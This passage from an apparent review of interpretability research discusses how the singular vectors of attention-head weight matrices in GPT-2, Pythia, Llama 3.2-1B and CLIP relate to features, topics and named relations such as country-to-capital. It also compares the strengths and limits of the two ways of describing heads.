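Each step measures how far the token's vector e points along the reading direction v_i, multiplies the result by the strength ω_i, and adds that amount of the writing direction o_i to the output. The directions v_i and o_i are singular vectors, and ω_i is the singular value. The reading directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the writing directions. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 steps.

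Elhelo and Geva's stretching score, σ, measures the combined strength of these steps. A token has a high σ when its vector points along the reading directions with the largest singular values. They therefore start from the same property of the matrix, but describe all the strong directions together.

The query-key matrix splits in the same way. If x is the vector at the attending token and y the vector at the token it might attend to, the attention score before softmax and scaling is

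Σ λ_i (q_i · x)(k_i · y)

A step contributes a lot only if x points along q_i and y points along the matching k_i. This condition helps explain what makes a head attend, which MAPS does not describe.

Cho and colleagues took the three strongest steps of both matrices for all 512 heads in Llama 3.2-1B. They used an existing tool, AutoInterp, in which a language model reads passages that activate a direction and writes a description. The tool then tests whether the description predicts which other passages activate that direction. AutoInterp used 16 passages to write each description and 28 to test it.

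Head 25 of layer 11 is the clearest example of a head with several relations. One of its query directions responds to words about festivals, and the matching key direction responds to months, holidays and seasonal events. When "pumpkin" follows "Halloween" in a sentence, the head attends from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween". This attention weakened when Cho and colleagues set the strength of that pair of directions to zero. Another pair in the same head responds to phrases such as "from" followed by a place, so the label "Halloween head" would cover only part of what the head does.

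Cho and colleagues show only a few such cases, and they measure the change in attention, not in the model's predictions. AutoInterp gave many of the directions a score of zero. High scores would not prove much either, as they acknowledge, because the tool can also produce plausible descriptions of random directions.

They also tested whether singular vectors can place heads in a continuous space, with similar heads close together. They represented each head by its strongest query-key step and calculated the distance between every pair of heads. On 256 sentences, heads that were closer in this space tended to have more similar attention patterns, but the correlation was weak. With about 130,000 pairs, even a very weak correlation is statistically significant. The space also leaves out the value-output matrix, so a head that turns "Chile" into "Santiago" and one that copies "Chile" could occupy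 the same point if they attend in the same way.

Most of the paper addresses the more general question of which words supply information and which absorb it. Cho and colleagues measured how much each of 800 words changes a model's answers to 150 questions. Names of famous people change the answers more than common words do, and the names' vectors vary less from sentence to sentence. In Llama 3.2-1B, the vectors of words that carry more information also point more strongly along the heads' key and value directions. This links the singular vectors to the model's behaviour without relying on AutoInterp's descriptions, but the finding applies to heads in general and does little to distinguish one head from another.

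### Whether singular vectors match what a head uses

Even a random matrix has singular vectors, so they need not correspond to anything meaningful. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked when they should align with features, which here are directions in the model's vectors that represent some property of a token.

Franco and colleagues began with an artificial model that represented 20 observable features in 10-dimensional vectors. They trained a head to attend whenever one feature was present in the attending token and another in the attended token. After training, the strongest query direction pointed along the first feature and the matching key direction pointed along the second. The other features had become perpendicular to these two. When there were several pairs of features, the most important pair aligned first and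 the others followed. The researchers also proved that this alignment must occur under certain conditions.

Nobody knows in advance where the features are in a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, a few terms of the sum above should account for the attention. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John. In the Pythia-160M heads that other researchers had linked to this task, one to four terms were typically enough. The pattern developed during training and disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors without changing the singular values. Results were similar for most of the GPT-2 heads tested.

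The result is consistent with alignment, but other explanations remain possible because the features themselves were not observed. Franco and colleagues found that the steps contributing most to attention often had some of the smallest singular values. Cho and colleagues' descriptions in Llama 3.2-1B cover only the directions with the three largest singular values, so they may miss the directions that matter on a given sentence. Franco and colleagues studied only query-key matrices, so their evidence does not cover what heads write.

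*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) studies value-output matrices in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP turns phrases and images into vectors in a shared space, so a researcher can describe a writing direction as a combination of phrases. For one direction in layer 22, the phrases were "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". For one in layer 23, they were names for several shades of red.

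Gentile and colleagues replaced the singular vectors in CLIP's last layer with versions rebuilt from such phrases, and the model classified images almost as well as before. No method they tried could rebuild every vector completely, even with 50 phrases per vector.

They then removed single directions to change the model's behaviour. CLIP often misidentifies birds photographed against the wrong background, such as a water bird on land. Removing the directions whose descriptions concerned backgrounds raised CLIP's accuracy from 73.5 to 82.7 per cent overall, and from 47.9 to 70.6 per cent on the group of images it found hardest. Removing the same number of random directions slightly lowered accuracy. An earlier method that removes whole heads reached 81.8 and 68.0 per cent, slightly less than removing single directions. The same approach did little to suppress unsafe content. Given an unsafe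 text query, CLIP retrieved the right safe image 29.5 per cent of the time, up from 29.3 per cent.

### Directions compared with named relations

Singular vectors have advantages over a list of relations. They can reveal functions nobody thought to test, give one head several descriptions, and describe its attention as well as its output. A relation label applies to the whole head, but the experiment with bird photographs shows that removing only part of a head can be useful.

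But one direction can't express a relation such as country to capital. A single step of the value-output matrix always writes along the same o_i, and the source word changes only the amount and the sign. One step can raise the scores of capitals in general, but a head has to combine several to put Santiago first for Chile and Cairo first for Egypt. Someone who described each step separately might find "South America", "cities" and "the Middle East" without noticing that together they link countries to their capitals. Singular vectors are therefore better suited to topics, such as winter or Halloween, than to rules that pair each word with another.

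Named relations are also easier to check than written descriptions of directions. Anyone can rerun the list of capitals on a head, get the same score and compare it with the scores of random matrices. A written description depends on the language model that wrote it, and both GPT-4o and AutoInterp can describe patterns that are not there. A head can pass a relation test with only a small share of the pairs, but anyone can inspect the pairs it failed.

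Researchers could use the two methods to check each other. They could delete one singular direction at a time from a capital head in GPT-2 xl and score the head again on the same 43 countries. If the score depended on a few directions, their descriptions might explain how the head produces capitals. If the score fell gradually over most of the head's 64 directions, the relation would describe the head better than any list of its directions.
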